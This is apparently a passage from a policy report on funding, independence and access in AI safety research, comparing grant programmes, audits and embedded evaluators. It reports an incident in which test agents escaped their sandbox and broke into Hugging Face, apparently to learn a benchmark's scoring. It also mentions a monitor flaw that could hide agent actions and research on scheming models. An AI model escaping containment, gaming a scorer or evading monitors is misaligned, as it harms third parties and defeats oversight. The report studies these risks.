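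Credits probably cost the company less than their face value, and they bring researchers to its product. They may still help a doctoral student who has an idea but no computing budget. A single-company programme can also be quick and simple because there is no coalition to consult. But it offers the least protection against influence, since the company lists the topics, chooses the winners and can close the programme whenever it likes.

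### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Payment by developers is a more serious problem in an audit, because the auditor judges one particular company and that company is usually the client. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts use confidential information to check developers' claims about safety and security. They note that philanthropy and payments from developers fund the groups that now assess AI models. Such a group may soften its conclusions to keep its access to future models.

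They would protect auditors with several rules:

- The auditor's fee must not depend on what it finds.
- Lead auditors may not directly own shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the audit must disclose theirs.
- Audit firms must keep auditing strictly separate from other work, such as consulting.
- People who move between auditors and developers, in either direction, must wait for a cooling-off period.
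- Contracts should follow standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

The companies could correct factual errors in a draft but could not veto its conclusions. The auditor would record their objections and its response to them.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid relying on any one client for a large part of their income. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. Such a limit would be hard to meet in AI because there are so few frontier developers. If a firm audited all six members of the Forum, charged each the same and did no other work, each client would supply 16.7% of its income. The firm would need at least seven equal clients to get under 15%, and ten to stay within 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that firms could earn money elsewhere.

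Even with all these rules, an auditor would know that the client might not hire it again. Brundage and colleagues therefore discuss other sources of payment, including a regulator's fund, large businesses that use AI, and a levy on the whole industry. Insurers might also pay, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk. The paper recommends none of these options yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026.

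Some of the paper's contributors work for Apollo Research, METR and other groups that already assess models, so they know the pressures first-hand. They may also benefit if audits become more common. Most of their rules would suit a grant programme just as well. For example, a research group could disclose how much of its income comes from developers, and a fund could publish the contract its grantees sign.

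### The designs side by side

| Design | Who pays | Who sets the agenda | Who selects | Who controls publication | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Four developers and four philanthropic backers | Meridian at first, now the Forum | Reviewers it has not named | Unclear, as the grant agreement is not public | The Forum, or backers who stop paying |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies, philanthropists and investors | AISI | A Selection Board, though funders may add their own scores | Decided case by case | AISI, or backers who stop paying |
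| Health Effects Institute | The EPA and vehicle makers | HEI, with advice from sponsors | An independent Research Committee | HEI, which publishes all results | Either main sponsor could cripple it by leaving |
| AILuminate | MLCommons and its supporters | A mixed working group | No grants; the group writes the test | MLCommons | MLCommons |
| Single-company grants | One company | That company | That company | Depends on its terms | That company |
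| Proposed AI audits | The audited company, until there is a better source | The auditor, within common standards | The company, within standard terms | The auditor writes the report; the public may get a redacted version | The company, unless a law requires audits |

HEI gives its sponsors the least control over a study once they have paid. The Alignment Project is probably next, but it lets funders score applications and has flexible publication rules, both of which allow sponsor influence that HEI prevents.

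### State interests and other objections

A government that chooses the research has its own interests. When OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said that alignment research would tackle it. The UK government also spoke of keeping its position as a world leader in AI research. A ministry that wants people to use more AI may prefer research that makes AI safer over research that suggests not using it. It may also want to keep some findings about weapons or cyber attacks secret.

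Other governments and philanthropists help pay for the Alignment Project, which should dilute any one country's aims. AISI also has no model to sell, so its interests differ from the companies'. But that difference only helps if the sponsors want different answers. HEI's two main sponsors often wanted opposite ones, because the EPA had rules to defend and the vehicle makers had to pay to meet them. A board that both could accept was therefore likely to be fair. The Alignment Project's governments and companies mostly want the same thing, which is for AI to be safe enough to spread. Adding a government sponsor doesn't reproduce HEI's balance unless that government is prepared to hear, and publish, that a product should be held back.

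Outsiders may also choose worse questions because they know less about the newest models. AISI has responded by hiring people with that knowledge. Its more than 100 technical staff include former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it has priority access to leading models. This narrows the knowledge gap, but the former employees bring some of the companies' outlook with them, and staff may later want to return to the industry. HEI has a neater solution, in which sponsors say what they need to know but don't choose who does the research. The same arrangement seems possible for AI.

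As with the AI Safety Fund, donors can stop paying even if they have no say in the decisions. If OpenAI withdrew, the Alignment Project would lose enough money for about 12 average-sized projects.

Public funding can also end. The EPA gave HEI $25 million for 2015–2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019), and HEI's *HEI Sponsors* lists the agency's Office of Research and Development among the institute's supporters. The EPA formally began to break up that office in September 2025, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Eliminated Office of Research and Development* (2026). The effect on HEI's budget is not yet clear. HEI still published 17 major reports in 2025, but it was designed to balance two sponsors and would lose that balance if only the industry kept paying.

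Longer commitments would help, because a company that has promised five years of funding can't immediately cut it over one unfavorable result. An endowment would protect researchers for longer still. An industry-wide levy would go further, because each developer would owe its share whatever the research found. Companies could set up a levy by binding contract, but those most worried about the results could refuse to sign.

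## Does the source of the money change what is studied and found?

Rules that keep developers out of grant decisions are worth having only if funders' money changes research. There is good evidence that it does in medicine. This effect is usually called sponsorship bias, a tendency for funded research to favour the funder in its questions, results or conclusions. It doesn't require fraud, and researchers may not notice it in their own work. Money could affect research in four ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

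| Route | How it works | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of topic | The funder pays for some questions and not others | Differences in subject between funded and independent research; the funder's internal papers |
| Design | Researchers pick a comparison, measure or sample size that makes a welcome answer likelier | Study plans, set beside independent studies of the same question |
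| Reporting | Awkward results come out late or never, or the conclusions are rosier than the data | A register of every study begun, to check against those published |
| Future grants | Researchers avoid annoying a funder they may need again | Researchers' careers over many years; confidential interviews |

A funder can also get these effects without pressuring anyone. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose methods already suit it and then leaves them alone. In the paper's example, drug companies funded and promoted only scientists whose methods tended to show that anti-arrhythmic drugs, which steady the heartbeat, were safe and effective. Many of those scientists became prominent because of the money, and each may have been honest. A funder's promise not to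 interfere with grantees therefore doesn't prevent bias in how it chooses them.

### Drug and device trials

Medicine has the best evidence because it has thousands of similar studies, most of which declare who paid. In 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review that combined 75 papers. Each compared trials sponsored by a product's maker with trials that had other funding. Together they covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

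Cochrane gave its results as risk ratios, which divide the share of sponsored studies with a given outcome, such as a favourable conclusion, by the share of other studies with that outcome. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 50% of the other studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the sponsored studies did.

| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
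|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 | Not stated in the summary |

The last row is evidence of influence through reporting, since the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often. Influence through design is harder to find. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other trials in most standard signs of a badly run trial, such as poor randomisation, and sponsored trials were better at hiding from participants and staff who was getting which treatment. According to Medical Xpress (2017), Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, said that no standard tool for judging trials counted industry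 sponsorship as a risk.

Some of the bias may come from what researchers compare the product with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of industry-funded trials, most of which compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the sponsor's drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be technically excellent without showing whether a rival's drug is better. Part of the gap also has a more innocent explanation, which is that companies have good reason to spend their trial budgets on products they already expect to work.

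Research might favour a sponsor less often when it has other funders too, which would be an advantage of a pooled fund. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that, among the most-cited industry-sponsored trials of those years, results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 funded by industry alone (92%) and 85 of the 106 that also had other funders (80%). But companies may choose to pay alone for the trials they are surest of, so the difference doesn't prove that a second funder makes a trial more neutral.

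These numbers are an imperfect guide to the Fund. A drug trial tests one company's product, and that company's sales may depend on the result. Most of the Fund's grants pay for building tests or defences, and the same test can be run on many companies' models. It is also less clear which result a developer would prefer, since a high score on a virology test may impress a customer but alarm a regulator. Safety tests are also about harms, and Cochrane had only four papers on those. The confidence interval is so wide that sponsored trials might report favourable results on harms about a third less often than other trials, or nearly three times as often.

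A biased benchmark could be worse than a biased drug trial in one respect, because it gives a misleading answer every time somebody uses it rather than just once. Uplift studies are the closest match to drug trials because they compare people who have a company's product with people who don't.

### The Council for Tobacco Research

Tobacco is the best-documented case of steering research by topic. In 1954 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, with the public relations executive John W. Hill. He had persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than avoiding it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*.

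The Council had distinguished scientists as advisers and funded independent university researchers. By 1986 it claimed to have spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, accept that much of this work was good. But most of the money went to research unrelated to the effects of tobacco on health. Lawyers usually decided on the grants, and they rejected any proposal that acknowledged smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They preferred basic research on cancer, or studies that might find another cause of lung disease, such as keeping pet birds.

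Reading the papers one by one would not have exposed this. *The Science for Profit Model* explains that a methodologically sound study can still be "safe" for an industry because of its subject. The motive became clear only when litigation brought out the companies' internal documents. A 1998 legal settlement ordered the Council's dissolution. The grants had been useful in court. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of every university and medical school the Council had supported.

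The tobacco industry also influenced research through study design. The 16 Cities Study measured exposure to secondhand smoke at home and at work. Its researchers combined data from workplaces that restricted smoking with data from workplaces that didn't, and the industry could cite the results to argue that exposure at work was low. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* found that the same data, presented differently, showed significant exposure at work. The cigarette maker RJR had been closely involved in the study's design, which the researchers never clearly disclosed.

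Unlike the Council, which avoided studying the harms of its backers' product, the Fund pays people to look for such harms. The Forum also requires its members to acknowledge publicly that their models carry risks. But the Council's history is a reason not to treat good individual grants or eminent advisers as proof that a programme is impartial. The Council's impartiality depended on who could reject a proposal and on what grounds, and the Fund has not published this for its own proposals.

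The food industry is a milder comparison. In one study, 40% of industry-sponsored projects concerned lack of physical activity and only 10% concerned highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Between 1959 and 1971 the sugar industry funded work on a vaccine against tooth decay and on enzymes to break up plaque, which diverted attention from eating less sugar (*Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest*). Both inventions would have been useful without reducing sugar sales. Research on AI safeguards has a similar appeal for developers, because a good safeguard lets a company release a model it might otherwise have to hold back. Safeguards can still be worth studying, but a programme that studied nothing else would not address whether to release the model at all.

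Researchers disagree about whether companies skew research agendas. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some authors found no significant change in academic agendas as research became more commercial. It criticises the evidence on both sides for relying on case studies, surveys and interviews, because researchers may not be aware of what has shaped their interests. Internal records are better evidence, and *Scientific Meetings in Medical Oncology* summarises a review of 36 studies of industry sponsorship, seven of which used them. Those seven showed companies trying to redirect whole areas of research towards topics that suited their legal and policy positions. No comparable set of documents about the Fund is public.

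### Money from technology companies

Abdalla and Abdalla looked for similar ties in computing. They checked the public CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards from large technology companies. Their list of companies included all of the Forum's six current members except Anthropic. Of the 149 professors with enough information, 77 (52%) had received such money. Of the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 (58%) had.

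These figures are uncertain because information is missing for 118 professors. The overall share would be 29% if none of them had taken company money and 73% if all of them had. The share among professors working on AI generally was also 58%, so there is no sign that the companies favoured ethics in particular. Abdalla and Abdalla found ties for 32 of the 33 ethics researchers when they also counted student funding and past jobs, but under that definition a single internship years earlier is enough. They did not compare what the professors concluded, and they say they can't prove that the companies intended to influence anyone.

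Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, used funding acknowledgements to study about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The industry-funded share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. By their measure, 12% of industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Industry funding therefore seems to be associated with influence over the field. Higher citation rates don't show bias, though, because companies may fund better researchers or give them more computing power. The data also predate the Forum.

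The most detailed recent evidence on which topics get studied comes from research on social media, where scientists also depend on companies for access to what they study. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It found such ties in 49% of the articles, but only 20% had a tie that a reader could identify from the article. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

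The 49% is a broad measure, since an article about Facebook would count if just one author had recently written a paper with a Google employee. The pattern of topics is more informative. Industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. That fits the suspicion that companies would rather study their users' behaviour than their own products. But Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues can't tell whether the companies changed researchers' interests or chose researchers whose interests already suited them.

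The choice of statistical standard can also help a company. In one study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with a p-value below 0.1. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least this large if there were no real effect, and the usual limit is 0.05. In later work with academics on possible harms to the 2020 US election, the team corrected for having run many tests, which is stricter. One result was a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump after people stopped using the platform. Its p-value rose from 0.015 to 0.076 after the correction, so the team treated it as not significant, although it would have met the 0.1 limit used in the well-being study.

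Correcting for many tests is good practice, and different teams may have had good reasons for different rules. The example still shows why researchers should set such rules in advance and apply them equally to favorable and unfavorable results.

Undisclosed ties have also turned up in writing on AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises one paper for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had company affiliations. The paper called for policy based on scientific evidence, and one of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research.

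All these studies measure ties, topics or attention. A comparison of results from company-funded and independent AI safety research, like the one Cochrane made for drugs, is much harder to find. It would need many studies of the same question, with their funding disclosed.

### The topics of the Fund's calls

Academics who write about the risks of AI and related technologies list a much wider range of concerns than the Fund's three open calls cover. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues mention risks to individual well-being, public health, economic stability, democracy and the environment. Gnewuch and Ruas add autonomous weapons, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies.

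| Concern | Place in the Fund's open calls |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A whole call |
| Cyber attacks | A whole call |
| AI agents that people can't identify or oversee | Most of the third call |
| Harm to democracy | At most indirect, through research on marking AI-generated media |
| Privacy | Only as one thing to check in those marks |
| Jobs and economic stability | None |
| Mental health and well-being | None |
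| The environment | None |
| Autonomous weapons | None |
| Concentration of power | None |

The gaps are large, but they are only weak evidence of the companies' influence. The Fund was too small to cover everything, and some of the philanthropists who helped pay for it may have wanted the same focus.

The Fund's priorities can be compared with those of programmes without company money. In autumn 2024 the UK government ran a call that overlapped with the Fund's first two by eight days. The call covered research on how people use and misuse AI, on risks in particular sectors, and on making society more resilient, according to *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme* (2024). That is broader than the Fund's focus and closer to the academics' lists. But the British AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, which names no company as a backer, pays for research on misuse and cyber attacks, so funders with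 no model to sell also care about the dangers the AI Safety Fund chose.

The Fund's tests measure the AI models themselves, which weakens a possible objection that its biosecurity and cybersecurity calls concentrate on malicious users. Companies in other industries have used that focus to draw attention away from their products. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues cite oil companies' support for work on personal carbon footprints and gun lobbyists' emphasis on mental health. But if one of the Fund's tests shows that a model gives good advice on making a weapon, the result reflects badly on the model as well as on the person asking. The Fund also paid for Apollo Research's work on AI agents that scheme, a risk that doesn't require a malicious user.

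A more worrying omission is the conduct of the companies. In its calls, the Fund did not suggest studying whether developers keep their safety promises, whether their own tests are any good, or whether they release models too early. Judging by their titles, none of the 11 second-round grants covers these questions either. The answers could embarrass the backers much more than another warning about what AI can do. An innocent explanation is that the Fund asked for technical research and some of these questions are about management. But testing a company's published safety claims is technical work that the Fund could have asked for.

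### Design and reporting in the Fund's grants

The lessons about design from drug trials apply in reverse to uplift studies. A drug company usually wants to find that its product makes a difference, so it benefits from a weak comparison, whereas a developer whose model might help an attacker usually wants to find little difference and so benefits from a strong one.

Suppose that 10% of novices can complete a task without help, 30% with the internet, 40% with an AI model and 50% with an expert coach. The model's uplift is 30 percentage points compared with no help, 10 compared with the internet and −10 compared with the coach. All three figures are correct, but a summary that gave only the last could make a dangerous model look harmless. The Fund's cybersecurity call asked for several comparisons of this kind, which is good design if researchers report all of them and explain which resources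 a real attacker would have.

A small sample can help a developer in the same way. If a study has 30 people in each group, and 80% of those with a model succeed compared with 60% of those without one, the uplift is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 43. A company could truthfully announce that the study found no statistically significant uplift, even though the best estimate was large. A drug company with the same numbers could not advertise a statistically significant benefit.

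The Fund's limits of one year and at most $600,000 make a large trial difficult. There is no evidence that the companies set these limits to keep samples small, and the same grant would pay for more in a computer-based study than in a laboratory one. Still, the second round's two uplift studies may have small samples, so their confidence intervals are worth reading before their conclusions.

A funder's influence on the reporting of results would be almost impossible to detect from the Fund's public record. Medicine developed trial registers partly so that outsiders could see when a study went unreported. The Fund has no equivalent for its first round. Ten of the 12 recipients remain unnamed, so outsiders can't tell whether their results were published, delayed for security reasons or dropped.

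The Fund could fix much of this with little effort by publishing a list of every project and requiring grantees to acknowledge its funding. This would not interfere with reviews for dangerous information, because a project's title can be public while its details stay private. The Frontier Model Forum announced its separate laboratory study in advance, so outsiders will at least know if the results never appear.

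### Future grants and unwelcome results

There is little evidence in any field on researchers' hopes of future money. According to *The 'snowball effect'*, a paper on young researchers funded by the alcohol industry, few people have studied how scientists decide whether to seek such funding. Companies do sometimes punish institutions. Abdalla and Abdalla report that Imperial Tobacco stopped its usual support for a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students helped to bring charges against a shop for selling tobacco to a minor. But researchers who decide not to propose a study because they expect such a response leave no record of that decision.

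No public case suggests that the Fund has punished a grantee. The best evidence against that worry is that SecureBio received another grant after publishing an alarming result. In April 2025 it published the Virology Capabilities Test, with results showing that leading models outscored most expert virologists. That December the Forum, by then in charge of the Fund, announced SecureBio's new grant as part of the second-round awards.

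How much this proves depends on whether the result was really unwelcome. It was certainly not reassuring, since it gave regulators a reason to worry about models already on sale, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all backed the Fund, could see their own models' scores. The grant would have been a poor choice for companies that wanted only comforting results.

In June 2025 the Forum said it was "pleased to share" news of the test and presented the project as part of its safety work, rather than treating the result as an embarrassment. A high score can also be good publicity, because it suggests that a model is strong in biology. Reflection, which is not one of the Fund's backers, wrote in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that its model was among the highest performers on the virology test and came first of 13 models on SecureBio's related test of human pathogens. These statements appear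 in a risk assessment, so they may be candour rather than boasting, though few companies would mind such publicity.

The finding also posed little threat to the backers. It applied to several companies at once, so it put none of them at a disadvantage to a rival. It did not show that any company had broken a promise, and a developer could respond by improving its safeguards without withdrawing a model.

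The virology test is therefore good evidence against the claim that developers' funding leads only to reassuring results. It is much weaker evidence that a grantee could publish findings that damage a particular backer. A better test would be a funded study showing that one backer's safeguards fail where the company has said they work, or that the backer broke its own safety rules by releasing a model. FAR.AI's work on adversaries or the University of Illinois's work on computer-using agents could produce the first kind of result. If either does, it will matter how soon the paper appears, whether it names the company, and whether the researchers get another grant.

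## Can outside researchers reach the models where the risk arises?

Even researchers free of the funders' influence may be unable to study the models where the risk arises. The AI Safety Fund's original rule, which the Frontier Model Forum announced in April 2024, was to pay only for research on deployed models. The fund later relaxed this rule only for biosecurity, and no public record suggests that any company offered grantees an unreleased model.

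The limit was practical because the Fund could give researchers money but not access to unreleased models. A project that needed such a model would have stalled if its developer refused. Deployed models are also the ones that the public, including criminals, can use. The Virology Capabilities Test showed that researchers can learn a lot by asking them good questions.

Through a public interface, though, a researcher sees only a model's final behaviour. If a model refuses to help with a computer intrusion, the researcher can't tell whether it lacks the skill or a safeguard stopped it. With a closed model, which the developer keeps on its own computers, several other things stay out of sight:

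- models that the company already uses internally but hasn't released;
- training, including whether it rewarded the model for cheating;
- the permissions that the company gives its own agents, and how closely anyone watches them;
- versions without safeguards.

Open-weight models are a partial exception, because researchers can examine their internals and remove their safeguards. But researchers still can't see how the company trained such a model or used it before release, and their findings may not apply to another company's closed model.

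### Four levels of assurance

In their proposal for audits of AI companies, Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much confidence the results deserve, using AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's own claims.

| Level | What the auditor works from | A question the audit can answer | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
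| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Does this particular system have the properties the company claims? | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less reliance on the company's statements | Does the company as a whole manage its risks, including those from models it uses only internally? | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
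| AAL-3 | Evidence on all relevant systems, processes and risks, with few assumptions | Do the company's claims survive checks on things that lower levels take on trust? | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same, with fewer assumptions still | Could the company be deceiving the auditor about anything important? | Not yet feasible |

Research through a public interface falls below the first level, because Brundage and colleagues define an audit by its "deep, secure access to non-public information". They want auditors to interview staff and to see a model's internals, its training, the company's records of safety decisions and how it divides its computing power. Auditors could use a copy of the model saved partway through training to find when an unwanted behavior appeared. They could check logs of agents used inside the company to see what the agents did and whether anyone noticed, and ask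 staff why nobody acted on a warning.

Some outsiders had part of this access before 2026. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. The tests of GPT-5 included scheming, cyber attacks and planning laboratory work. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that they had tested each other's public models with some external safeguards relaxed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. This gave a direct competitor better testing conditions than a university researcher would normally get.

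METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, went further with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a release was imminent. This resembles AAL-2, although the companies approved which non-public facts METR could publish.

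More access doesn't guarantee an informative test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said it is "very difficult" to draw conclusions about a model beyond the settings in which it was tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, added that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents. Such groups are becoming more common inside the companies.

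### Testing without an invitation

Researchers who have no agreement with a developer must use ordinary accounts, and red-teaming looks much like an attack. A tester who tries hundreds of ways to get past a safeguard may break the provider's terms of use and lose the account. American law adds to the risk, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical controls. Companies may rarely sue honest researchers, but the possibility of a lawsuit could easily put off a doctoral student who can't afford a lawyer.

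In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to make two promises to people who test their models in good faith and follow company rules for reporting flaws. The legal promise was not to sue them, and the technical one was not to suspend their accounts for this work. Because an attacker could pose as a researcher, the researchers suggested having independent bodies such as universities vet applicants, or having companies offer a fair appeal to anyone they suspend.

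*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for testers to report flaws, and disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs. It also calls for a central body to pass reports to every company affected, since a trick that works on one model often works on others.

In 2023, OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* already gave researchers some legal protection. OpenAI promised not to take legal action over accidental, good-faith violations of the policy, to treat the research as authorised under the computer fraud act, and to waive any of its terms that would interfere with the research. In return, researchers could test only the systems OpenAI allowed and had to keep their findings confidential until its security team authorised release, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

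That policy fits conventional security flaws better than it fits much of the research the Fund supports. If a model gives dangerous advice to anyone who asks, the finding may not count as a vulnerability, because no one had to break into a system to get it. A researcher may also want to publish without waiting for the company's permission.

Developers seem to have adopted the wider proposals only in part. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still urging companies and policymakers to create safe harbours for good-faith safety research and audits. Their proposal would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, so that someone is still liable for harm from careless testing. Even a generous safe harbour would only help researchers test models they can already access.

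### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was internally evaluating two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark for computer intrusion, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model that refused fewer requests than a public model would. The agents found a way out to the internet. OpenAI said they were trying to solve the benchmark and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions.

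A researcher with a grant for work on deployed models could not have examined the unreleased one. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have been public by then, but an outsider with a public account would have faced its ordinary refusals and could not have tested it inside OpenAI's systems. The danger came from skill combined with weaker refusals and a test environment that failed to contain the agents. The outsider could have measured only skill, and only in GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker model.

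Tests of public models could still give a general warning. Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Berkeley who is also listed as a vice president at Meta, points to ExploitGym and a related project, CyberGym, as evidence that frontier agents can find and exploit real software flaws. Someone who knew those results had reason to expect that agents could carry out an attack like this, but could not have known that OpenAI's test environment would allow one.

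METR and Redwood Research documented the incident afterwards, and METR reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This differs from the motive OpenAI had described, and it matters for prevention because hiding the answers would do little to stop an agent that is trying to work out the scoring. An outsider could hardly have challenged OpenAI's explanation without seeing the agents' records.

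METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, according to Soni and Mehraj's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

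No one can know whether such a review would have prevented the July attack if OpenAI had arranged it earlier. But the pilot shows that two outsiders could find serious problems within three weeks in a system that no one could have inspected through a public account.

### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, in an essay that also called for slower development. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, then pledged "employee-like access". People call these outsiders *embedded evaluators* because they work inside a developer, with its staff and systems, for weeks or months. Later that month six companies signed a White House accord with a weaker promise to work with some kind of independent auditor or evaluator.

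Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. When it named Faculty, it had not yet decided what the evaluators could see or how they would report.

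In mid-October Anthropic said it had begun giving METR employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out what the company looked for in evaluators, including independence, which rules out holding equity in Anthropic, and expertise in how tests go wrong. Six METR employees worked in Anthropic's offices using its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

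OpenAI took longer. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups, each with a separate task.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own controls or those of later models, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models | Models during training, to find and correct faults | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
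| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and the monitoring of agents | METR sets the priorities for the first part; the second had only preliminary agreement |
| Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with no payment |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors would receive source code, training data, technical documents and saved copies of models, as each evaluation required. Depending on the task, they could also talk to the researchers and engineers responsible. A Fund grantee working through a public interface would not have any of this access.

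The outside groups still had less access than OpenAI's employees. Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access would not be "employee-level" or "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff had to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI had not approved in advance.

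OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time. The writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of groups and noted that no law had required OpenAI to admit them. But he concluded that the company had not kept Altman's promise, and Altman's own words make that hard to dispute.

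By early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained publicly that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). That is much narrower than the plan in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which covered training, evaluations and internal use. Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite answer. None of the four seems to have published results from these pilots by then, and Transluce had barely started. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow Transluce's pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

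### Who controls what the public learns

Both companies had promised evaluators freedom to publish. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to report key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had used the phrase "editorial independence". But according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October.

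Anthropic told Reuters that this did not fairly describe all of its talks, and that evaluators it already knew would control their methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to approve reports. But new firms may need that freedom most, because they have no reputation to protect them. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

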